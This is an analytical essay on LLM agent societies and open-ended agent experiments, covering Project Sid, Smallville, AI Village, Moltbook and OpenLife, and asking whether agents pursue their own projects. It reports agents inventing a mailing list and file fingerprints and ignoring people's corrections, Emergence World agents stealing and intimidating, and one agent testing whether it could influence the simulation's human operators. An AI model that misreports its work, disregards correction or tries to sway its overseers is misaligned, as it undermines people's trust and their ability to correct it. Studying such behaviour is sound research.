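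The constitution's new tax rate of 5 to 10 percent can be traced to the description of Thorin, an anti-tax influencer, which gives roughly that range as the right rate and describes 20 percent as "incredibly high." The designers also scheduled the reform. They prompted agents to say what should change and what limited them, and they prompted the election manager to draft amendments.

Even so, the three influencers had to persuade 25 other agents, and they could have failed. They did fail in a simpler design without the social, goal and grounding modules, where payments rose after the vote whichever side the influencers were on. The researchers ran each version four times. They removed the modules together, so the result does not show which of them the influence depended on.

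The agents spread an opinion, much as Smallville's residents spread the news of a party, and voted on it. They did not come up with taxation, elections or the idea of changing the tax rate. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that real long-term progress would require agents to develop their own rules and that starting with existing laws was a step toward that.

### Twenty priests and five hundred neighbors

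The religion in Project Sid is Pastafarianism, a real parody religion whose followers worship the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The designers made 20 agents its priests. They described one priest, Norman, as determined to convert as many people as possible and wrote that he "cannot help" inviting others. They also gave him a method, a talent for presenting the faith in terms of other people's interests.

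The published results on culture come from a single run with 500 agents, not the thousand described in BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, because runs of over 1,000 overloaded the Minecraft server and left some agents unresponsive. The 500-agent run lasted two and a half hours. About 200 agents started in six towns and the rest in the countryside.

Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both numbers grew steadily and were still growing after two hours. But an agent that said it rejected the Spaghetti Monster would also count as a direct convert, and because no agent could lose its status, the count could only go up. The count measures how far the vocabulary spread, not how many agents adopted the religion.

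If a convert did start recruiting others, its aim would still come from the designers, by way of the priests.

The other cultural themes are more promising because no designer asked for them. Agents in Woodhaven talked a lot about the environment, and pranks were popular in Clearwater. Elsewhere in the run there were dance parties, talent shows and meditation circles. The towns produced more of these themes per agent than the countryside did, even though agents could talk anywhere.

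The local differences have several possible explanations. A language model wrote the personality of every agent except the priests, so Woodhaven may have started with a few nature lovers. Agents also knew from the start that Woodhaven was in a forest, which is enough to suggest ecology to a model. Testing whether the interest in ecology arose from the residents' interactions would require reading their descriptions and rerunning the town with different names and people.

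To find the themes, the researchers told a model to summarize the agents' goals and include keywords for common ideas and memes. They then searched for those keywords. This method can show that many agents mentioned tree planting, but not that any of them kept planting trees.

### The pasta party

Yang told Mitchell about an event that comes closer to a project. Altera's chief technology officer, Shuying Luo, entered a simulation to check on it and found torches all over the ground. The team spent a long time working out why they were there. Some agents had failed to find certain villagers, decided they were lost and told the mayor, who proposed a search party. The mayor's son had recently converted to Pastafarianism, and a priest was about to hold a religious event. The son suggested combining the search and the religious event in a "pasta party" where everyone would plant torches to guide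 the lost villagers home, and he persuaded others to join.

Yang called this "completely emergent", but then explained that the designers had told the priest to spread his religion and the mayor to run the town. The search party follows from the mayor's job, and so do the torches, since they were for the search. The religious event follows from the priest's job.

The son combined an errand from one agent with an event from another into a single plan that had a practical purpose and several participants. The designers did not supply this combination, and none of the five sources explains it alone. The aims came from the descriptions, the news came through conversation, and a light to guide the lost home is a very old story. The plan is the best example of initiative among the events in Project Sid, but the evidence is an anecdote from one run, and Yang says that the runs turn out quite differently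 each time.

### What the agents could not do

Ahn and colleagues list other limits besides the lack of innate drives. Their agents cannot see and reason poorly about space, which restricts what they can build together. Because the language models were trained on human writing, the simulations cannot show how democracy, money or communication would arise from nothing. Andrew Ahn, one of Altera's founders, told MIT Technology Review that the models understand human social dynamics well enough to mirror them.

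Members of the public who played with Altera's agents found them too independent. Yang told BBC Science Focus that an agent would say "I want to do my own thing" and run away. This sounds as if the agent had a project of its own, but players would see the same behavior if the program prompted the agent to keep its current subgoal, although the public version may have used different prompts.

Altera had adjusted this balance deliberately. *What is Project Sid?* explains that agents advanced fastest through the game's technology when they talked little and concentrated on their goals, but that these agents failed at tasks that required cooperation. Altera's designers therefore changed the agents to pay attention to others while keeping their own goals. An agent's stubbornness depended partly on this design choice.

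The company moved from games to general computer use at the end of 2024 and now calls itself Fundamental Research Labs, according to Prosus (2025), one of its investors. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment on roles. *Emergence World* (2026), a later platform for agent societies, cites Project Sid for "spontaneous role specialization" and notes that Project Sid's population ran on a single model. The newer platform lets researchers compare single-model populations with ones that mix models.

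### Four players and a dragon

The most informative successor, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), has only four agents. The researchers gave them one aim, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final monster. The agents played by writing short programs and could talk through the game's chat. Their instructions contained no strategy or roles, only the remark that "the players decide how to share the work".

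Ten minutes in, a player named janesick proposed a division of labor. Another, auratian, answered with a different plan within a minute, and the players soon settled into roles. One looked for food and beds, one searched underground for diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the portal to the next part of the game. The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

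This is clearer evidence of self-organization than Altera had. The agents negotiated their roles in writing, so GPT-4o did not have to infer them afterwards. Killing the dragon did not require them to specialize either, since a single Claude Opus 5 agent has also done it, with the help of 37 ready-made tools. The roles were also flexible. The player who began by gathering food later destroyed six of the ten crystals that healed the dragon.

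The designers still supplied more than the goal of defeating the dragon. The remark about sharing the work assumes that the players will share it. The designers also gave the players general instructions to keep pursuing the objective, to record lessons in a shared memory, and to save their work in progress and next steps whenever the program shortened their context. These instructions help keep a project going for a day, much as Altera's instruction to keep a subgoal does. Faldor and colleagues also note that the model already knew a great deal about Minecraft, presumably including the usual route to the dragon, and that they describe only one run.

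Within those limits, the agents worked out thousands of steps toward a single supplied goal. To locate the dragon's portal, janesick threw two of the magical eyes that fly toward it, recorded their paths and calculated where the lines crossed. The result was off by only 43 meters. The four players had been running about a hundred programs an hour, but they ran only 56 in total during the day or so that the session continued after the dragon died.

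## Abandoned plans, repetition and drift in long runs

The four Minecraft players pursued one goal for more than a day of real time, whereas Smallville's short run left little time for a project to go wrong. An agent that really holds an aim should return to it after an interruption and stop taking steps that no longer serve it, and longer runs test whether it does both.

Projects in long runs tend to fail in one of four ways. The agent forgets something it needs to know, repeats itself, acts on a false belief that its own records keep confirming, or gradually loses the character its designers gave it. These failures have different causes, though any of them can look like a loss of interest to an observer.

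### Forgetting

Tom Moreno remembered what he had to discuss at Isabella's party but not that the party was happening, because only one of the two memories was included in his prompt. If each memory had a 70 percent chance of being included, independently of the other, Tom would recall both 49 percent of the time and only one 42 percent of the time, so half-remembered plans would be almost as common as complete ones.

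The problem gets worse as memories accumulate, because the space for them in the prompt stays the same. If an agent stores 100 memories a day and the prompt has room for 25, a quarter of its memories fit on the first evening, but only one in forty after ten days.

Park and colleagues noticed an effect of this kind within two days, when residents began drifting to less typical places, such as the bar at lunchtime. They explain that as the residents' memories grew, the program had more trouble finding the relevant ones and had more known places to choose from. The growing memory changed how the residents carried out a plan, which is a milder failure than dropping it.

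### Repetition

Forgetting can cause repetition, since an agent that does not know it has eaten may eat again. But an agent can also repeat itself even when its whole history is in the prompt, because another similar day is a likely continuation of a long record of similar days.

Gong and colleagues tracked exact repeats over eight weeks of their 60-day simulation. In the four simpler methods, the share of repeats rose by 5 to 7 percentage points a week, and in most of them it reached 35 to 60 percent in the later weeks. In the full system, it stayed between 1 and 3 percent. All five methods used the same 2026 model, so the difference came from the software around it. Telling the model to avoid errors the researchers had already seen helped only a little, reducing near-duplicate actions from 73.5 to 62.8 percent.

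Part of the problem was that actions succeeded too often. A failed experiment gives a researcher something to do the next day, but a routine that always succeeds can go on unchanged. When the model could choose how an action turned out, it tended to choose success, even when the researchers asked it to consider setbacks. The full system therefore has the model write several versions of an action, with outcomes from good to bad, and picks one at random. A separate step then judges whether the action could really happen. Without the random choice, the share of actions that did not go as stated fell from 49 to 19 percent, and exact repeats rose from 2 to 8 percent.

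Repetition can also make a character seem stable. The method with the most near-duplicate actions scored highest for consistency, at 56.5 out of 100, compared with 52.1 for the full system.

*Project Sid* describes agents that get stuck repeating the same actions. Its 49 explorers found diamonds, which earlier researchers used as a test of skill, within about half an hour, but their collection leveled off at about 320 kinds of item in repeated runs. This plateau is weak evidence of abandoned plans, because the agents may have stopped exploring or may have kept exploring without the skills to get anything new.

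### False beliefs that feed on themselves

The same paper illustrates another failure with an example. Someone asks a villager what it is eating, and the model answers "a bagel", although the villager is eating nothing. The program includes this answer in later prompts, so the model concludes that the villager has food, and the villager stops looking for any. The villager drops its plan because of a false belief that would have been a sensible reason if true, not because it forgot the plan.

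Even a low error rate is dangerous if errors stay in memory. If one statement in a hundred is false, the chance of at least one false statement among a hundred is 63 percent. Other agents can also pick up the error. For example, if Abby promises Bob a pickaxe but goes exploring instead, Bob may try to mine with a pickaxe he does not have.

Altera's remedy was an action awareness module, which compares the result an agent expected with what happened. Agents with the module collected more kinds of items than agents without it. The check is possible in Minecraft because the game keeps an inventory. To check many other beliefs, such as how many people have signed up for a party, an agent has to look for the evidence itself.

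### A real party in the park

AI Village, a project of AI Digest, gives language-model agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat that members of the public can join. In 2025, four of these agents organized a real event in San Francisco, a good counterpart to Isabella's party. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the staff let the agents choose their next goal, and the agents chose to write an interactive story. When the staff hinted that this was a little unambitious, the agents added an event for 100 people, an idea suggested on Twitter. A staff member then wrote down the combined goal for them. The event was therefore closer to a goal supplied to the agents than to one they came up with themselves.

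The agents worked on it for two hours a day over about a month. OpenAI's o3, responsible for finding a venue, invented a budget and sent one email to a venue in 26 days. Claude Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with another venue before learning that it cost $7,500. The staff eventually told the agents to pick a park, and o3 chose Dolores Park.

Then o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contents, although several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the help desk. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that a language model summarized, o3 also reported digital fingerprints of files that were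 not there.

This was the same problem as the imaginary bagel, on a larger scale. The agents wrote their own memories and tended to accept one another's statements without checking them, so several written records soon supported a single invention. The empty file made the problem worse because its existence seemed to confirm the story.

True information could also be lost. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made illustrations for the story and emailed one to the other agents, who ignored it. Gemini did not follow up, and the illustration never appeared in the finished work. AI Digest has not worked out why the false list stayed in the agents' shared memory while the real illustrations did not.

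On 18 June, 23 people came to the park according to the recap, or about 25 according to the timeline. A volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, read the story aloud, the audience voted on what should happen next, and Opus corrected the text during the performance. The agents drew about a quarter of the crowd they wanted, and they had a good deal of help. Besides the corrections about the venue and the list, users had to teach them to paste web links instead of typing them from memory.

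### Loss of character

An agent can also drift from its assigned character. As it accumulates experiences, facts about its values and background make up a smaller share of the memories searched to produce its agent summary.

Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues tested a remedy in *ID-RAG*, using Concordia's election in Riverbend. They wrote an identity record for each of the two candidates, the conservative Alice and the progressive Bob. Each record held about 16 short facts, such as that Bob values modernization, and the program stored it apart from the candidate's memories. The researchers compared three versions:

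- The program inferred each candidate's identity from memory, as usual.
- The program put the whole record into the prompt.
- The model wrote a search query suited to the situation, and the program added only the matching facts.

Each run covered seven simulated hours. The researchers ran every version four times with each of three language models. Every hour, they gave Alice and Bob a quiz of 20 questions about themselves and scored how close the answers were in meaning to the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

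Without the record, GPT-4o scored about 0.56 and GPT-4o mini about 0.53, and both scores declined during the day. In the last hour, searching the record raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.51 to 0.58 for Alice and from 0.52 to 0.60 for Bob. The gains are modest, given that the agents could consult the record during the quiz.

The record also shortened the runs, as this comparison with the usual version shows:

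| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Matching facts only | 19% less time | 58% less time |
| Whole record | 41% less time | 22% less time |

Platnick and colleagues attribute the savings to fewer circular conversations, which went on until the game master ended them. They suggest that the whole record was too much text for the smaller model.

GPT-4.1 also rated how well each action suited the character. Alice's actions scored higher with the record than without it when she ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, while Bob's results were more mixed. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored about 9 out of 10 in every version, apparently because its agents kept having the same conversations. Repetition also made agents look very consistent in the 60-day simulation.

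Seven hours is a short time for a simulated candidate to lose its character. The experiment measured whether the candidates remembered their values, not whether they were still trying to win, and a candidate could forget that she is a conservative but keep campaigning.

Agents can also change their character openly. Ng and colleagues compared three levels of water use in their simulated desert. In one set of runs, 9 of the 25 agents changed their stated moral boundaries at the lowest level, but only 4 did at each of the two higher levels. Every agent in the harsher runs died, which cut short its chance to revise its profile, so the lower counts are weak evidence that hardship preserves character.

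### Longer runs and newer models

Long social simulations are still rare, partly because they are slow and expensive. Gong and colleagues estimate that seven simulated days with ten characters cost $103 and took ten hours in Concordia, compared with $7 and 71 minutes in their own system. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, finds much stronger evidence that agents can complete limited tasks than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months.

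*Emergence World* ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days of continuous real time. The agents had assigned roles, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and could die if they ran out of energy. The towns had the same rules and starting conditions and differed only in their language models.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 |
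| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 |

The researchers report one run per town, but they ran each town several times and saw the same general pattern. They mostly used cheaper models, so the results do not show what the strongest models of 2026 would do.

Agents in the Claude town kept its institutions going for the whole run and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, though 98 percent of the votes were in favor. In the Gemini town, agents kept up elaborate stories that had no basis in the town's actual state. The researchers call this "shared hallucination". False beliefs that agents confirm for one another were therefore still a problem in 2026.

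The mixed town also had a false record, similar to the 93-person list. The survivors voted to create a new member called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. They spent several days preparing for the arrival and published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. The false record came from the town's own software, and the preparations made sense to anyone who trusted it.

Another long project in the same town was more successful. On day 12, Lovely, an agent with the role of community anchor, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions and registered four predictions to check later. The post cited four earlier papers written in the town, one by an agent called Kade. Lovely also built a brick monument to agents who had died. Both Lovely and Kade ran on Claude, and they kept this work up while other agents stole and set fires.

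AI Village organized a second event in June 2026, with newer models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, another summary by a language model, the agents had a venue, a date and a sign-up page by the first afternoon, and they held the event five days later. This was much faster than in 2025, but the comparison overstates the newer models' improvement, because Schiavo worked with them from the start, offered them two venues and signed the rental agreement.

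More than 70 people signed up for the show and 15 came. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to answer its first cue because it was rewriting its memory notes, which carry a project from one day to the next. Kimi K2.6 went silent during its part for a similar reason. Meanwhile, eleven other agents had the goal "Surprise each other!", which has no obvious end. By closing time, one of their online galleries held 253 pages, many of them documenting small changes in the event or in the gallery itself.

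Programming agents show the clearest progress. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tests agents that build browser games over several hours and about a thousand calls to the model. The software shortens their context several times, so they have many chances to forget the task. Even so, between 96 and 100 percent of their work served the assigned goal. On large tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed its original plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent in the last quarter of the run, though all of its work still served the goal. Most departures were sensible changes, such as adding features approved after the agent wrote its plan.

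Newer agents are much better at remembering an assigned goal, at least when they have one well-defined job. Better models have not eliminated repetition, which was still severe with Gong and colleagues' simpler methods in 2026. It is unclear whether newer models stay in character better, because the election experiment used older models and nobody seems to have repeated it.

### Weak memory or no aim

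The agents may have had no aim, which a change in the prompt was enough to show, or they may have had one but failed to act on it because of poor memory. We make the same distinction with people. If a woman keeps forgetting the date of her own party but starts on the invitations whenever somebody reminds her, she evidently wants to hold it. We would be less sure that she did if she kept buying balloons after learning that the party was cancelled.

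Forgetting fits the second reading best. Tom had a reason to go to the party and lacked only the knowledge that it was happening. Park and colleagues did not try reminding the four interested absentees on the morning of the party. If a reminder had brought them to the cafe, that would support the memory explanation.

The AI Village agents also returned to their event after many distractions. Visitors asked them to write emails about budgies and look at pictures of cats, but a month later the party still took place. Staff mostly corrected the agents on facts and methods, although they once told them to concentrate on getting people to come.

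Repetition is harder to blame on forgetting, since Gong and colleagues' characters repeated themselves even when the model had their complete history. The full system added stored goals, setbacks and outside events, so the model had needed help moving a project forward as well as remembering it.

The search for the mailing list could support either reading. The agents ignored people who told them the truth, which suggests that they didn't simply lack information. But their own notes still contained the false claim, and if they assumed it was true, the search was reasonable, since 93 contacts would have been very useful for filling a park.

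Gemini's attempt to get a phone account supports the skeptics better. The agents had wanted to call venues, and Gemini had been trying to register with TextNow, an internet phone service. After they settled on the park, they had no venue left to call, but AI Digest reports that Gemini kept trying to get the account.

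## What agents do when no project is assigned

Gemini's attempts to get a phone account began as a step toward a goal that AI Village staff had written. Researchers have also given models memory and the means to act, but no task, to find out whether they take up projects that nobody assigned. Many of these agents play no character, so their behavior reflects the model and its instructions more than a persona.

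### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models as agents, three times each, for ten cycles per run. Each agent's instructions included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". The agent ended each cycle with a private note to itself, and the program immediately started the next cycle with the full history in the prompt. The agent could also store memories in a database and write to a human operator, who normally only replied.

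Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophized about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3 decided to build a knowledge base and picked ant colonies as its first subject. Ants mark good routes with scent, and some computer algorithms imitate this. The model proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to steer the simulated ants away from bad routes. It wrote out the algorithm, analyzed a simple case with two routes, and wrote a test program it could not run. In the last cycle it found four bugs by reasoning through the code. The instructions do not mention ants or algorithms, so this is a new aim in the sense used for Smallville, followed by several derived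 steps.

Other topics are harder to credit to the agent. The operator told one Gemini agent that the experiment was about "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

Three of the six models showed the same pattern in all three runs. If each run had fallen into one of the three patterns at random, a model would have had a one in nine chance of doing so. Szeider set the models to answer with little or no randomness, which makes repeated runs more alike, but Grok had the least random setting and still showed all three patterns.

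The experiment is a weaker test of persistence. The o3 project lasted for the whole run, but the agent never had to recover it from memory, because the earlier cycles were still in its prompt.

### Reading without acting

Models were far less active in a much larger experiment. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models the files of an invented public service, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables, with some work left unfinished, including reviews awaiting a decision. In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns, the prompt was "Do what you want" or something equally open.

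Agents read the records in 97 percent of these runs, but they produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19 percent. In 80 percent, the agent wrote no file and continued until it ran out of turns or time. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, agents produced something in 86 percent of runs. In a nearly empty directory, the productive share was 16 percent, about the same as with the records, so a lack of material does not explain the low output.

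In about a third of the open runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so some of the idle agents might have started work if a person had been there to answer.

The models again differed widely. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while Apertus-8B did so in 90 percent of its runs, though in more than half of them it wrote only generic filler. Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 32 percent. It had been busy in all three of its runs in Szeider's experiment, but Szeider had told it that it "must proactively choose what to explore". Most of its activity there was also reflection, which Kozachek and Srivastava did not count as production.

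Training models on specific tasks may make them worse at acting without an assigned one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that open models explored little when researchers told them to look around freely, and that reinforcement learning on specific tasks could reduce their exploration further.

### Free weeks in the AI Village

The agents in AI Village have more resources, including their own computers and an audience. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the project grew to 27 agents running eight hours a day. Staff set most of the goals, but every few weeks they let the agents choose.

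AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes a week in 2025 when the agents had no assigned project. Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a newsletter with eight articles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro set out to document faults in the platform. Most of these faults were probably the agents' own mistakes. AI Digest reports that in another free week that December, the agents again started by documenting supposed bugs, until one of the project's creators reminded them that most were user error. They then built dashboards and a set of rules for managing their memories.

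Nobody seems to have asked for the bug reports, so they are a new aim of a sort, and the agents took it up again months later. However, the agents kept having the same problems with their computers, which could have prompted the idea anew each time.

A bot that fetches NASA's astronomy picture of the day is better evidence of persistence. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) lists NASA bots among the projects that agents chose in the week of 6 October. The following week, staff assigned every agent a personal website, but AI Digest records that o3 was still debugging a picture bot alongside its site, so it had apparently continued the project beyond the period set aside for it.

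Staff regularly replace such projects, so it is unclear how long they would last if nobody interfered. In February 2026, a staff member told the agents that they could write in their memories that the previous goal was over.

### Moltbook

The largest collection of agents without a common task is on Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit that opened to AI agents in late January 2026. Within days, the agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, based on crustaceans and molting, and to have started writing manifestos against humanity.

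Agents visit Moltbook on a schedule. They typically run on OpenClaw, a free program that stays active on the owner's computer and wakes the agent at intervals, a feature known as the heartbeat. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that Moltbook's installation file instructs the agent to add the site to this routine. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. From 5 February, it did this every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. The instructions also include the line "be the friend who shows up".

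Owners supply much of the rest. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files where owners set an agent's beliefs, personality, topics and posting rules. Owners can also tell an agent what to post, and for a time a security flaw let people post as any agent.

Researchers who deploy their own agents on the site use similar methods. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, a timer prompted each agent every 20 minutes to carry out seven steps in order, giving each agent about 400 sessions in a week.

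Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days, written by over 120,000 agents. Very little of this activity was sustained:

- 91.4 percent of authors never commented under their own posts.
- In 85.6 percent of threads with comments, no comment received a reply.
- Only 3.3 percent of the links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms.
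- Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7 percent had stopped more than two days before the end.

The researchers write that the agents had no memory across sessions and no genuine goals. The claim about memory is too strong as a general description, since OpenClaw provides a memory file, but the figures do show that agents seldom returned to a conversation, whatever they remembered of it.

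Old copies of Moltbook's instruction files show how much the checklist mattered. When the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell by 88 percent. Around 1 March, the site told agents in a new version not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48 percent. The same version made replying to comments on one's own posts the first priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part did not rise over the next four days. Agents evidently did not follow every item on the checklist, though four days is a short test.

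Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person gives orders at odd moments. Li measured this as follows:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li scores accounts by how irregular the gaps between their posts are. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classes the 15.3 percent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 percent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. None of six themes that attracted wide attention, including Crustafarianism, began with an account that posted at clearly regular intervals. One of these themes,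 agents' talk of "my human", echoed a suggestion in the site's instructions.

However, irregular timing is weak evidence of a human author. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may also post off schedule because somebody mentioned it or because its owner's laptop shut down, and that it can decide not to post at all. If a timer wakes an agent at equal intervals and the agent posts with probability *p* each time, independently of its earlier choices, the coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its check-ins scores 0.71, and only one that posts at more than three-quarters of them scores below 0.5. Li's method would therefore fail to label many agents "autonomous" simply because they were selective.

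This kind of selectiveness cannot raise the score above 1, but posting in bursts can, and software also posts in bursts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active surviving agents acted irregularly, with typical gaps of under four minutes between actions, a pace too fast for a person to sustain.

Li's main check is a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents needed new login credentials. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 percent of those posting in the first six hours, which Li attributes to attentive owners. This contradicts Li's explanation for the high share of regular accounts over the next few days, which is that they needed no manual setup and returned before the owners did.

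Humans may well have started Crustafarianism, but the timing does not prove it. Perfectly regular posting would not prove that the religion was the agents' idea either, because an owner could have written it into an agent's files.

### Twelve weeks without an assignment

The best evidence that agents keep working on projects they chose themselves comes from *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026). Its six agents, which also run on a modified version of OpenClaw, had long-term memory, internet access and a budget, and nobody directed their daily activity for about twelve weeks.

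At first, the agents did little except respond to messages. OpenClaw's standard instructions described the agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals". In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed this text and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". The share of messages that agents sent without a recent prompt then rose steeply. The researchers made other changes during the run and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new description from the agents' own development.

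Some of the work continued for weeks. An agent called uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another, liv, turned models of artificial life into animations made of text characters. A third, sami, wrote essays, collected 20 of them in a book and sold a copy to a stranger for $5 on day 85.

Selling a book arguably served an existing goal, because the agents had a budget to maintain. The music is a stronger candidate for a new aim that lasted well beyond a session, since nobody assigned it and it earned no money. The agents' writing also diverged between early April and mid-May. Differences due to their underlying models should have been visible from the start, so the divergence suggests that accumulated memories also mattered.

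The agents still had a lot of support. Humans opened accounts for them and repaired failures, and from 9 May gave each agent $15 a day because none could earn enough to support itself. Separate processes supplied each agent with possible actions and prompted it with reflective questions. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model that is good at solving assigned problems is much worse at finding useful problems for itself.

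The five simulated towns of *Emergence World* had no overall goal either, but each agent had goals that came with its role. An agent called Mira began testing whether posts on the town's billboard could influence the humans running the simulation. That may be a new aim, but each town's roles included a scientist and a behavior analyst, and such tests would be almost routine for them.

### Whether "do what you want" is a task

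In none of these settings did the agents start from nothing:

| Setting | What kept the agents active | What the instructions supplied | Tools and audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider | A new cycle as soon as the last one ended | Freedom to do anything, and a demand to choose something | A memory database; an operator who answered |
| Kozachek and Srivastava | Another turn, up to 50 | One short sentence | Files and a programming tool; no audience |
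| AI Village | Fixed working hours | A request to choose a goal | Computers and the internet; other agents and the public |
| Moltbook | A timer | A checklist and the owner's files | Posts, comments and votes; other agents and human onlookers |
| OpenLife | A timer that agents could adjust | An identity as artificial life | Internet, payments and memory; humans and other agents |
| Emergence World | Energy that ran down | A role with goals, and a list of prohibitions | Over 120 tools; nine other agents |

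Skeptics can argue that telling an agent to do whatever it likes is itself assigning a task, and that a model trained to follow instructions will comply by producing something that looks like a personal project. In December 2025, for example, AI Village staff announced that the agents' "new goal" was to choose a goal. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which describes an agent that sets its own tasks, also accepts that "there is no absolute open-endedness".

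This is a good objection to calling the activity spontaneous, but it does not explain what the agents chose. A pupil told to write about anything she likes still picks her own subject. Szeider's instructions likewise explain why o3 started a project, but not why it chose the topic of repelling ants. Kozachek and Srivastava also found that most agents did nothing when given open permission, which shows that such permission does not work like an ordinary task.

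The choices seem to depend partly on dispositions that a model acquires in training. Szeider's agents began with the same instructions, no character description and no memories, so neither a persona nor experience can explain why GPT-5 always carried out projects and Opus always turned to philosophy. In Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment, the models that produced most in the nearly empty directory also tended to produce most among the public-service files (rank correlation 0.79). All these models learned from vast amounts of human writing, so the habit of continuing familiar stories does not fully explain the differences between them. The further training that each company gives its models is a more likely source.

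These dispositions can change with an agent's surroundings. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in Emergence World, the all-Claude town recorded no crimes and the Gemini town recorded 683. But in the town that mixed models, agents running on Claude also began to steal and intimidate.

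## What removing components and changing conditions has shown

The towns in *Emergence World* differed only in their models, so the models are the most likely cause of the difference in crime. Researchers could study where projects come from in the same way, by removing the planning procedure, the memory stream or the sentence about a party, then rerunning the town to see which projects disappear. They have removed many components from simulated societies but have rarely checked how this affected the agents' projects.

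### The Smallville interviews

Park and colleagues tested the parts of their design by interviewing the agents. They wrote 25 questions about self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections, from "Who is running for mayor?" to what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning. After the two game days, four versions of each agent answered the questions. The versions differed in how much of the agent's memory stream they could use. Paid online workers wrote a fifth set of answers in character, after each had watched a replay of one agent's life and looked through its memory stream.

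One hundred evaluators then ranked the five answers to one question from each area by believability. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a relative of the Elo chess rating system. Two versions with equal scores would each win about half of their comparisons with each other.

| Source of the answers | TrueSkill score |
|---|---|
| Agent with its full memory stream | 29.89 |
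| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human worker | 22.95 |
| Agent without any of its memory stream | 21.21 |

With TrueSkill's standard settings, the full version would beat the one without reflections in about 69 percent of comparisons, and the one without any memory in about 93 percent. All the differences were statistically significant except that between the human workers and the agents without memory. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the human score is a low standard for comparison. Four of the 25 workers wrote answers so poor that other workers had to redo them.

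The interviews show that memory helps an agent talk convincingly about its life. The animator Abigail Chen denied knowing Rajiv Patel when she lacked her observations, but described his enthusiasm for poetry and art when she had them.

The interviews do not show which component produced a project. All the agents had lived through the same two days with every component working, and the researchers withheld memories only during the interviews. The agent Isabella, for example, had already held her party when she lost access to her plans. The evaluators also judged how believable the answers were, and an agent could describe a project convincingly in an interview but drop it the next morning.

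The comparison gives little evidence about planning because no version removed only plans. The effect of plans can be seen only in agents that already lacked reflections, where it was 1.24 points, the smallest difference between successive agent versions.

Park and colleagues say they did not rerun the town for each version because the runs would have diverged, making the answers hard to compare. They add that the interviews probably understate the differences, since an agent without reflections would have lived through a different two days. Avoiding reruns makes sense if the aim is to compare answers about the same life. But to find out where projects come from, researchers need to measure that divergence, and they can average it over many runs.

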